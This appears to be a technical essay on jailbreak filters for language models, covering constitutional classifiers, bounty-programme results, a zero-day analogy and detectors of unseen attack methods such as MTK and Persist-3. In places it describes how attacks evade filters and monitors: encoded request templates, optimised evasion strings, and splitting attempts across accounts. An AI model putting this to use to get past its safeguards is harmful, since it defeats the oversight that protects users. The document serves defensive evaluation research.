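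However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which is too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Some of these attacks used transformations absent from its training data. But the set of attacks was fixed, and Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise detection on their own attack collection, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

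A public trial followed in February 2025. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline.

The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, but in ordinary use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the filter.

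The first programme found no successes in 3,000 hours, which is compatible with the one success in the trial. If the rate of discovery is constant, the 3/n rule of thumb implies that it could still be as high as one per thousand hours.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

After more testing, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that reading requests and answers separately was a weakness, so they switched to the exchange classifier, which reads the two together. This is the existing input classifier, kept running while the model writes its answer, and it needed no special training. Using this larger classifier on answers increased the computation required by 50%.

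The two-stage cascade described earlier reduced the computation needed, and its final version uses an activation probe as the first stage, which adds almost none. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. During training, they average the probe's output over 16 tokens so that one odd word is less likely to cause a false alarm.

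The probe also improves detection. On attacks, its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe can catch some attacks that the classifier misses. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The system then decides on that portion using a weighted sum of both scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

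Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in a similar bounty programme with eight questions. They call an attack high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
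| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system saves a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it uses roughly 1% as much compute as the model it guards.

The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on few discoveries. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between programmes, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

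The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was an increase measured on 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,740 hours. By the same calculation as before, that result is compatible with a rate of up to one universal jailbreak per 580 hours.

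### What an adaptive test has to report

The same filter can look strong or weak depending on who attacks it and under what rules. Testers should report whether the attackers knew the filter's design, could see its scores or only its refusals, could run it privately, and got feedback on the quality of answers. They should also report whether the operator changed the filter or banned anyone during the test.

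The number of attempts and the hours spent both matter, since a program can make thousands of attempts in an hour. Hours are hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs, calibrated against participants' own accounts, to estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that relying on self-reported time may have made the estimate too high.

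Attackers' skill can matter more than their number. In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, no attack got answers to every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts working outside the programme nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Reports that count participants should therefore also describe their experience and tools.

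Testers also have to say whether an attack succeeds when it passes the filter or only when it produces a harmful answer that the attacker can use. The two can differ because disguising a request often makes the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer a set of difficult science questions under two attack methods, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The questions have four options, so 32% is close to guessing, but a model that scores 49% keeps a good deal of its ability.

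The programmer Simon Willison objected to the first programme's focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a novice needs reliable help with most steps of a long process. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so if the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, since a method that works on one question may well work on the next. An expert might also need help with only one step. Reporting how many questions each attack got the model to answer, and in how much detail, lets readers apply either standard.

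The grader also needs checking. In the public trial it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that a corrected rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. The refusal rate and the attack results must come from the same filter at the same thresholds, so the prototype's 3,000 hours of testing are weak evidence about a filter that refuses one request in 2,000.

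## Where the comparison with zero-day attacks holds and where it fails

Researchers who test a filter on attacks missing from its training data often call those attacks "zero-days", a term from software security. The comparison explains fairly well how such attacks get past the filter, but it explains less well what happens after someone reports one.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and signatures

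A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as running commands on another person's computer. An exploit is a working method of using that mistake, usually a program or a specially made file. A patch is a change to the software that removes the mistake. A vulnerability is a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the software's maker has had even one day to fix it.

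Definitions differ on when the zero-day period ends. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) defines the end as the day the vulnerability becomes public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual review, defines it as when a patch becomes available, which can be later.

Antivirus programs traditionally look for signatures that identify known malware. A signature can be a characteristic sequence of bytes or a hash, which is a short number computed from a file's contents. Analysts extract a signature from a malicious file and send it to customers, whose antivirus programs compare every new file with their list of signatures. A file that matches none of them passes, so an attack that no analyst has seen gets through however much damage it does.

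### How long zero-day attacks ran

Bilge and Dumitras measured how long attackers had used vulnerabilities before anyone disclosed them. They started with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Windows and Windows software. They used malware descriptions published by the security company Symantec to identify which malware exploited each one, and antivirus records from 9 million computers to find the hashes of the malicious files. They then looked for those hashes in a log of programs that people had downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008. The log covered both harmless and malicious files, including malware nobody had recognised at the time. If a malicious file appeared in the log before the vulnerability it exploited became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

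They found 18 such vulnerabilities, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks ran for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure. They report a mean of 312 days and a median of 8 months, but the dates they list for the 18 vulnerabilities give a mean of about 360 days and a median of about 9 months. They describe their durations as lower bounds because the log starts in February 2008, and any attack that began earlier would appear to start then.

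The 18 cases are probably not typical of all zero-day attacks. The method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years. It couldn't detect attacks through web pages, most exploits hidden in documents such as PDFs, or malware that changes its file for each victim.

Most of the attacks were also small, with those on 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities reaching fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Part of that rise may come from the measurement, since Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it.

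Current figures give the number of zero-days but not their duration. Charrier and colleagues recorded 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These counts include only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, and the researchers expect them to change as past incidents come to light.

The security company VulnCheck uses a broader measure, which counts vulnerabilities that attackers exploited on or before the day they received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that these made up 23.4% of the nearly 500 exploited vulnerabilities VulnCheck identified in the first half of 2026, down from about 29% in 2025. Not all of these were zero-days. A VulnCheck researcher explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day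 Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some had appeared in a public advisory before attackers exploited them, and received their CVE entry only afterwards.

The durations from 2008 to 2011 may no longer apply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities.

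### Matching the parts

Each term from software security has a rough counterpart for content filters.

| Software security | Content filter | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A region of inputs that the filter misjudges | Nobody knows where the region ends |
| Exploit | A reusable attack template | A template may work with some payloads and fail with others |
| Signature | A pattern learned from past attacks | An input that partly fits the pattern still raises the score |
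| Patch | A retrained model or an added rule | The weakness in the guarded system remains |
| Disclosure | A report from a user, researcher or bounty hunter | The report gives examples, not the cause |

Suppose a text filter can't read a certain encoding but the language model behind it can. The filter will then misjudge every harmful request in that encoding. An attacker can combine the encoding with instructions that get the model to decode it, then reuse this template with different payloads.

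Templates and exploits are the closest match in the table, and Piet and colleagues already call such templates exploits. In both fields, attackers often use new methods to pursue old goals. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, cite Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used program component that records events on servers. The flaw had been in the component for more than eight years before it became public. It let attackers run their own code on those servers, which they had done by other means for decades. Similarly, an encoded request carries an old payload in a new delivery format.

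Defenders in both fields also pay for early reports of weaknesses. At the time of Bilge and Dumitras' study, security companies paid up to $10,000 for an exploit and Google offered up to $60,000 for attacks on its Chrome browser, while buyers on the private market reportedly paid up to $250,000. Anthropic's first bounty programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. But engineers can often use a report of a software flaw to find the faulty code, whereas a reported jailbreak shows only some inputs that got through, and the developer still has to find out which others would get through.

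The comparison also blurs the distinction between the filter and the model it guards. In software security, the flawed program and the antivirus scanner are separate products. The language model corresponds to the flawed program and the filter to the scanner, since an attack does harm only if the filter passes it and the model then complies. Using "vulnerability" for the inputs the filter misjudges treats the scanner as the flawed program. This matters for repairs because a better filter leaves the model just as likely to comply with attacks that get through.

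### Repairing a flaw and retraining a filter

Engineers can often locate a software flaw exactly. Many vulnerabilities, for example, arise where a program copies incoming data into memory without checking its length. An engineer can find the line of code, add the check and confirm that the program now rejects data that is too long, whatever it contains. Bilge and Dumitras cite a study suggesting that more than 10% of security patches have bugs of their own, but engineers can usually say what a patch is supposed to guarantee and test for that.

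A learned filter's score depends on all its weights together, so a developer can't find a faulty line of code to fix, or mark out the misjudged region and remove it. The developer can add examples of the reported attack, retrain the filter and confirm that it catches them, but untested variants may still get through. The new examples can also undo earlier gains. When Tehabsim and colleagues adapted their detector to one attack family, it got worse at catching others on most models.

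A hand-written rule is easier to check and leaves the filter's weights alone, but it covers only what its writer anticipated.

Retraining a filter is more like issuing new antivirus signatures than like patching a flaw. In Bilge and Dumitras' data, 3,597 different malicious files were associated with the vulnerability that the Stuxnet worm exploited. A patch that removes the flaw stops all of them on every computer that installs it, whereas a signature stops only the files it matches. A change to the guarded system would be closer to a patch. For example, if an email assistant has no means of sending messages, no prompt injection can make it send one.

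### Two advantages of a learned filter

A learned filter can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, because it scores every input, whether or not it matches a known attack. Fomin's probe caught most jailbreaks from datasets left out of its training, though at a high false positive rate. A list of file hashes would have caught only exact copies of known attacks. Modern antivirus products also use broader rules. Most of the vulnerabilities in Bilge and Dumitras' study had a single associated signature, typically a rule written to recognise the exploit rather than one particular file, but those rules came after disclosure.

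The other advantage is that an operator who runs a filter on its own servers can replace it there, and every user's next request goes to the new version. Software patches reach users more slowly because users have to install them. Bilge and Dumitras cite an estimate that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms to stay fully patched. When they wrote their paper, 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 vulnerabilities they studied were still detecting attacks, in some cases more than three years after disclosure.

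Operators who download a filter and run it themselves don't get this benefit automatically. If Meta improves Prompt Guard 2, each operator has to install the new version, and some will be slow to do so.

### Two meanings of "zero-day"

Jibunoh and colleagues argue that research on learned detectors often uses "zero-day" differently from the security industry. People in the industry mean that the vulnerability is unknown to those who could fix it. In the research usage, the attack behaves in a way the detector hasn't encountered, which researchers often simulate by withholding known attacks from training.

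An attack can be a zero-day in one sense but not the other. Exploiting an unknown vulnerability may produce traffic that looks ordinary or resembles a familiar attack, and a new technique may rely on a vulnerability that has been public for years.

Jibunoh and colleagues reviewed 42 incidents they had collected and two databases, of 380 and 892 records, to find out which kind of novelty occurs in practice. Removing overlaps left 937 records, all involving a previously undisclosed vulnerability. About 71% of the cases in the smaller database came from memory corruption, a class of error in how programs handle memory. Jibunoh and colleagues conclude that claims of zero-day detection are often overstated, and that machine learning would help more if researchers used it to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

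The review is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Both databases list only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before disclosure or a patch, so neither could contain an attack that was new only in its behaviour. The 42 incidents are a somewhat fairer test, but several of their sources are also vulnerability catalogues.

Jibunoh and colleagues report a mean "zero-day window" of 34 days, and contrast patch times in their data with the much longer durations in Bilge and Dumitras's 2012 study. But their window comes from patch timelines, while Bilge and Dumitras measured the time from the first attack to disclosure, so the shorter figure doesn't mean that attackers now have less time before anyone notices. Jibunoh and colleagues also give 63 out of 344 as 47.7%, when it is 18.3%.

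The distinction is sound and applies to filters for language models. When a developer reports that a filter detects "zero-day jailbreaks", the evidence is usually a held-out-source test. The filter hadn't trained on those attacks, but somebody had already found, labelled and often published them.

The industry's sense of "zero-day" is also hard to apply to language models, because they have no agreed list of separate vulnerabilities. In 2023, Wei and colleagues described the weakness that encoding attacks exploit, so an attack using an encoding that no jailbreak has used before is a zero-day only if each encoding counts as a separate vulnerability. A developer would be clearer saying what was missing from training (a dataset, an attack family or a delivery format) and whether anyone working on the filter knew about it.

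### EVAX, a detector with uneven results

A detector of attacks on computer processors shows how much can depend on which attack researchers leave out. Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues (2022) described it in *EVAX*, a computer architecture conference paper published well before the current generation of language-model filters.

A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions it will need next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its memory systems, and an attacker can sometimes use them to read another program's secrets. One defence restricts this guessing but slows ordinary programs by 74%, so Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues turn it on only when their detector flags an attack. This reduces the slowdown to about 3.5%. A false alarm slows a program somewhat but doesn't block it.

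The detector's score is a weighted sum of 145 readings of events inside the processor. To get more training data, the researchers use a second model to generate artificial readings. This model trains in competition with a classifier that is trained to tell real readings from artificial ones, so each improves as the other does. The researchers then retrain the detector on both the real and artificial readings.

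They tested the detector on a simulated processor, leaving out one type of attack at a time.

| Attack | Caught when left out of training | Accuracy after retraining on it |
|---|---|---|
| DRAMA | 99% | not given |
| Medusa | 98% | not given |
| FlushConflict | 97% | not given |
| RDRAND covert channel | 95% | not given |
| MicroScope | missed | 99.3% |
| Leaky Buddies | missed | 99.0% |
| SMotherSpectre | missed | 99.7% |

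"Missed" here means that the attack leaked data before the detector raised an alarm. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues infer that those three attacks share some features with the training attacks, but too few for the detector to catch them in time.

Some of the attacks the detector caught presumably had similar attacks in the training data, because the researchers left out only one type at a time. Medusa is a variant of an older attack called Meltdown, and DRAMA exploits the same memory hardware as the Rowhammer attack. The 99% for DRAMA is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would do against an attack with no similar attack in the training data.

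The researchers already knew all seven attacks, so the experiment tests detection of unfamiliar behaviour, not of unknown vulnerabilities. They also used the same set of readings each time they left out an attack, instead of choosing the readings again. If examples of the excluded attack influenced the original choice, the detection rates overstate how well an attack that nobody knows about would be detected.

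Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues expect new attacks to require new weights and sometimes new readings, which the processor's maker would distribute as a patch. Like other patches, this one would protect only the computers that install it.

### Calculating exposure

The exposure window is the time from the first use of a new attack until a working defence against it is in place. It can be longer than the period Bilge and Dumitras measured, which ends at disclosure even if no patch or signature exists yet. If attackers make a attempts a day, the filter misses a share m of them, and the window lasts T days, then

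attacks passed = a × m × T

In an invented example, attackers use a new template 200 times a day, the filter misses 60% of these attempts, and the operator takes 14 days to deploy a defence.

| Case (invented example) | Attempts per day | Miss rate | Window | Attacks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 60% | 14 days | 1,680 |
| Faster response | 200 | 60% | 3 days | 360 |
| Better filter | 200 | 30% | 14 days | 840 |
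| Both | 200 | 30% | 3 days | 180 |

The faster response lets fewer attacks through than the better filter only because cutting the window from 14 days to 3 is a larger reduction than cutting the miss rate from 60% to 30%. Halving the window to 7 days would let 840 attacks through, the same number as halving the miss rate. To get down to 360 without responding faster, the operator would need a filter that missed only about 13% of attacks of a kind it had never seen. None of Fomin's corrections came close to closing the gap on unfamiliar data, so in many cases a faster response is probably the more realistic goal.

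The window is the time it takes to notice the attack, build a defence and deploy it. Suppose noticing takes 10 of the 14 days, retraining and testing take 3, and deployment takes 1. Cutting retraining and testing to 1 day would prevent 240 successful attacks, while noticing the attack in 4 days instead of 10 would prevent 720. This larger reduction is the reason to use alarms that flag unusual inputs before anybody has labelled them. Rushed retraining can also break something that worked before, which the formula leaves out.

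The formula assumes a constant number of attempts, but attempts may increase as a popular template spreads. If attackers make 20 attempts on the first day and 20% more each day after that, about 710 get through in 14 days and about 44 in the first 3. Shortening the window from 14 days to 3 therefore prevents 94% of the successful attacks, compared with 79% in the table. Attackers may also hurry if they expect a fix. In 2011, somebody sent the exploit file used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the vulnerability became public.

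It also assumes that the defence works perfectly from the day it arrives. If the retrained filter still misses 10% of attempts, another 20 get through every day. The total over 30 days is then 2,000 with a 14-day window and 900 with a 3-day one. The slower response therefore lets through a little over twice as many attacks, compared with nearly five times as many in the table.

Once a template becomes known, an operator can measure the window much as Bilge and Dumitras did, by searching stored requests for it and finding the date of its first use. This works only if the operator has kept those requests, which privacy rules may prevent. Variants that the search doesn't recognise would make the window look shorter than it was.

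A count of the attacks that get through is most useful when each one does a similar, limited amount of harm, as with spam. It is much less useful when a single success is enough, as when someone wants instructions for a weapon. If a filter misses 60% of attacks, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of succeeding at least once. That could happen within minutes of the template's first use, in which case a 3-day window would be no better than a 14-day one.

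## Detecting an attack method that nobody has labelled yet

In the exposure example, noticing the new attack took 10 of the 14 days. Operators can shorten that time with alarms that need no labelled example of the attack. One kind measures how much a request differs from data the operator already has. Another detects changes across a stream of requests. A third checks whether the guarded model produced something harmful after the filter passed a request.

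### Unusual is not harmful

An anomaly detector is trained on ordinary data and scores each new item by how much it differs from that data. Training requires examples of harmless requests but none of the new attack. However, the score measures rarity, and harmless requests can be rare in many ways. The first knitting pattern or medieval land deed that a user pastes in may score as high as an attack in a new encoding, while an attack written in polite, ordinary prose may score low.

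Because attacks are rare, most of the requests an alarm flags will be unusual but harmless. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million daily requests, suppose an alarm flags the strangest 1% and these include all the attacks. Staff then have 10,000 requests to read. At two minutes each, that takes 333 hours, or a full working day for about 42 people. One person could read only the strangest 240 in a day, so with one reader the alarm would help only if the attacks were among those.

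The vision-language detector of Liang and colleagues shows how much an anomaly score can vary between harmless datasets. For each layer of the guarded model, a small classifier estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a list of numbers and rebuild it, on these probabilities from 320 harmless inputs. It rebuilds unfamiliar lists less accurately than familiar ones, so the rebuilding error serves as the anomaly score. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 90% of about 200 harmless inputs from one dataset scored below it, then tested the detector on two other harmless datasets.

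| Guarded model | Alarm threshold | Mean score, SEED-Bench (harmless) | Mean score, MM-Vet2 (harmless) | Lowest mean score of any attack method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.071 | 0.008 | 0.106 | 0.382 |
| CogVLM | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.225 |

On all three models, the average score of MM-Vet2 items is above the alarm threshold. A few very high scores can raise an average, so this doesn't prove that most of the items set off the alarm. But the highest score in the dataset implies that at least 5% of them do on LLaVA, and the real share is probably much higher. The average AUC of nearly 1 applies only when SEED-Bench is the harmless data. With MM-Vet2 and the same attacks, it was between 0.968 and 0.982.

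Harmless requests that mention alarming subjects can also cause false positives. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested seven existing detectors on such requests, for example a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. The detectors flagged 4% to 6% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 3% to 55% of the alarming-sounding ones. A threshold that gives a tolerable false positive rate on one kind of harmless traffic may therefore give far too high a rate on another.

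### What "unseen" meant in two tests

Developers of detectors trained without attack examples often report that the detectors catch unseen attacks. Liang and colleagues trained their detector without jailbreak examples, but its layer classifiers learned from 100 plainly harmful requests. They tested it on five published jailbreak methods, most of them applied to harmful requests from a different dataset. The attacks were "unseen" in that they disguised requests in unfamiliar ways, but the detector had already been trained to recognise harmful requests. At a 1% false positive rate on SEED-Bench, it caught at least 99.8% of the attacks from each method. The researchers acknowledge that their tests can't account for attackers who deliberately manipulate the model's internal activations.

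The other detector is MTK, which Zhang and colleagues developed and Tehabsim and colleagues later tested. It compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful reference prompts. At every layer of the guarded model, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. That average is 5.5 if the ten nearest references are all harmless, and 35.5 if the nearest 30 are harmful and the next ten are harmless.

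The result is one number per layer. Harmless prompts tend to stay close to the harmless references through all the layers, whereas a jailbreak may start near the harmful ones and drift towards the harmless ones in later layers. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts flags sequences that don't fit the usual pattern. Using positions instead of raw distances makes the method less dependent on the scale of one model's activations.

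Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten jailbreak methods and measured an average AUC of 0.94 on Llama-2. In a separate comparison on attacks with machine-optimised strings, MTK caught 95% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. But a quarter of its harmless reference prompts also sounded alarming, so MTK had already learned from similar examples. Giving the other detectors such examples reduced their false alarms but usually reduced their detection rates too. This suggests that the examples alone don't explain MTK's result.

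They also attacked MTK with strings optimised to evade it. MTK caught 76% of these attacks on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna, while four other detectors caught 28% or less of the attacks designed against them. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, however, MTK missed most attacks on Llama-2 that used an optimised string. Both results can be correct because the attacks and settings differ, but they show that "unseen attacks" vary widely in how hard they are to detect.

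### A stream that no known attack explains

A single odd prompt is weak evidence of a new attack method, but a run of prompts that all differ from known methods is much stronger evidence. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a detector called Persist-3, described in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. It checks whether any known attack method explains the recent prompts, so a switch from one known method to another should not set it off.

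The detector reads the guarded model's activations and compresses them to at most 32 numbers. For each known method, or source, it measures how far a new prompt lies from that source's average, allowing for how much the source normally varies. It then converts the distance into a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of known examples that are at least as far away:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

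The n calibration prompts come from the source, and the developers kept them out of training. With 99 of them, a new prompt has a p-value of 0.02 if only one is at least as far away, and 0.40 if 39 are. A low p-value is evidence that the new prompt did not come from that source. If it did, under the same conditions as the calibration prompts, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

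After each new prompt, Persist-3 carries out these steps:

1. Compute a p-value against every known source.
2. Convert each p-value to −ln p, which is large when p is small.
3. For each source, average −ln p over the last 10 prompts.
4. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the source that explains the prompts best.
5. Raise an alarm if this minimum has been at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

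Suppose there are two known sources, A and B, and each of the last ten prompts has the same pair of p-values. The averages then equal the values for a single prompt. In the main experiment, the threshold was 2.556.

| Case (invented example) | p against A | p against B | Average against A | Average against B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source B explains the prompts | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
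| Neither source explains them | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.91 | 3.51 | 3.51 |

The first case is not a concern, because a p-value of 0.40 is ordinary for a prompt from B. An alarm triggered by any low p-value would go off here, since the prompts are far from A. In the second case, even the better explanation fits poorly, and the minimum exceeds the threshold.

Averaging limits the influence of one strange prompt. Prompts from a known source average a −ln p of about 1 against that source, so ten in a row would be very unlikely to average above 2.556.

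Requiring a third crossing matters mostly when attackers switch between known methods. Suppose the last ten prompts include five from A and five from B, each with a p-value of 0.40 against its own source and 0.01 against the other. The average against each source is then 2.76, so the minimum crosses the threshold even though every prompt is familiar. After one more prompt from B, the last ten include four from A and six from B, and the average against B falls to 2.39, below the threshold. The minimum has crossed only once, so there is no alarm. If the two sources were further apart, the crossing could last longer and cause a false alarm. The old source stops affecting the decision once 12 prompts from the new one have arrived.

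### How well Persist-3 works

Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods on four language models, withholding one method at a time. "Unseen" here meant that the detector had examples of other methods but none of the withheld one. Each stream in the main comparison contained 1,000 attack prompts. Some streams used one known method throughout, and the others switched halfway, either to another known method or to the withheld one. The researchers set the thresholds using only streams of known methods.

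They compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, a detector that never discards evidence. At each prompt, SR-DKW takes the largest p-value across the known sources and adjusts it upwards, because the calibration prompts are only a sample. An adjusted p-value below 0.5 raises a running total, and one above 0.5 holds it back. Many prompts, each only slightly unusual, can eventually set off the alarm.

| Result | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
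|---|---|---|
| Detected a switch to the withheld method | 0.458 | 0.648 |
| False alarms with one known method throughout | 0 of 1,835 streams | 0 of 1,835 streams |
| False alarms with a switch between known methods | 0.6% of streams | 0.3% of streams |

The cumulative method does better on both measures where the methods differ. When the researchers limited SR-DKW to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 0.377, so much of its advantage comes from using a longer prompt history.

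A long memory also makes the threshold harder to set. In a follow-up test with fixed thresholds, the share of streams from one known attack method that set off SR-DKW rose from zero with 40 prompts to 14.8% with 1,000. For Persist-3, the share rose only from 0.05% to 1.0%. An operator who uses the cumulative method should therefore set its threshold using streams as long as the real ones.

The zero false alarms in the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because the streams repeatedly draw on the same pool of prompts. With a new split of that pool and shorter streams, Persist-3 raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 streams that used a single known method. Its false alarm rate was 4.4% on streams that switched between known methods, and it detected 41.4% of switches to a withheld method.

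Some of the eleven withheld methods were much easier to detect than others. The detection rate correlated at 0.98 with a method's distance from the nearest known source, as measured by Persist-3's own scores. An attacker who slightly modifies a known method may therefore trigger no alarm. If the modified attack produces the same p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell them apart.

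### What the extra alarms caught

Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2 through two existing detectors, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, with and without a stream monitor. Once the monitor raised an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. The replay contained 1,729 attack prompts that had originally succeeded.

| System | Successful attacks flagged or escalated | Extra prompts escalated | Successful attacks per 100 extra escalations |
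|---|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | none | not applicable |
| MTK + Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% | 7.3 |
| MTK + SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% | 7.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | none | not applicable |
| Prompt Guard 2 + Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% | 5.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 + SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% | 5.8 |

The monitors escalated a further 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points of the successful attacks, but adding any alarm, even one that fired at random, would have raised the total. MTK alone missed 1,047 of the successful attacks. If it flagged about 62% of prompts here, as it did on streams of known methods, it left about 11,000 of the 29,200 prompts unflagged, and a random 100 of those would contain between nine and ten successful attacks on average. The same estimate for Prompt Guard 2 gives about six.

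On this rough estimate, the monitors did no better than chance at choosing which prompts to escalate. The researchers note that they haven't fairly compared the monitors with another kind of alarm that escalates equally often. Staff can still use Persist-3 to find something new to investigate, because it looks for new methods rather than successful attacks. The evidence for using it to decide which requests to block is much weaker.

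### Ordinary traffic mixed in

Every stream in these experiments contains only attack prompts. A real service receives mostly harmless requests. Like prompts from a new attack, these don't come from any known attack method, so Persist-3 could flag a run of homework questions as a new attack. Its published false alarm rates cover only known attacks.

An operator could run it only on requests the filter has flagged. This might reveal a new method that the filter sometimes catches, but not one that it always misses. Also, when attacks are rare, most flagged requests are harmless.

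Harmless traffic could instead serve as another known source. Attacks would then cause an alarm only if they made up a large part of the recent requests. Suppose there are 400 calibration prompts, so that −ln p can't exceed about 6, and harmless requests average 1 against the harmless source. Three extreme attacks among the last ten requests would give an average of 2.5, just below the threshold. An alarm would take four, and four attacks in ten requests would almost never happen by chance in pooled traffic where one request in 10,000 is an attack.

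Keeping a separate stream for each account makes more sense, because a persistent attacker may send dozens of attempts in a row. It would still miss someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts or mixes them with ordinary questions. In one stress test that alternated between known and withheld methods, Persist-3 raised an alarm during 45% of the withheld stretches when the methods switched every 12 prompts, but only 8% when they switched every three. It still raised an alarm at some point in 61% of the streams that switched every three prompts.

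Pooling many attackers also causes false alarms. In streams that contained only known methods, Persist-3 raised false alarms in 61% of streams when the method switched every five prompts and in 2.7% when it switched every 40.

### Recognising a jailbreak by its effects

The payloads and formats of jailbreaks change, but a successful jailbreak always makes a model answer something it would normally refuse. Piet and colleagues use this fact in a method they call active monitoring, which complements the detector they trained on labelled prompts.

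After the guarded model answers a prompt, a moderation tool checks the answer. If the tool rates it harmful, a language model separates the prompt into the exploit and the payload. The system then combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, and a small model, Mistral-7B, answers all ten combinations. The system flags the original prompt if Mistral-7B's answers contain harmful content from at least five categories.

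Using ten categories distinguishes a reusable jailbreak from a prompt that drew a harmful answer for some other reason. If Mistral ignores the new requests and keeps answering the original one, all the harmful answers fall into one category. If the supposed exploit has no effect, Mistral should refuse most of the requests. Only a working, general-purpose jailbreak should produce harmful answers in many categories.

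At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. (The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the true positive rate, but its tables show 95.9% detected and 4.1% missed.) It caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, partly by design, because the first check rules out attempts that draw no harmful answer. The retrained version of the ordinary detector missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate, so active monitoring is the weaker method on familiar attacks.

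It did much better on AutoDAN and GCG, the two automated attack types absent from the dataset. The detection rates below cover only the attacks of each type that produced harmful answers.

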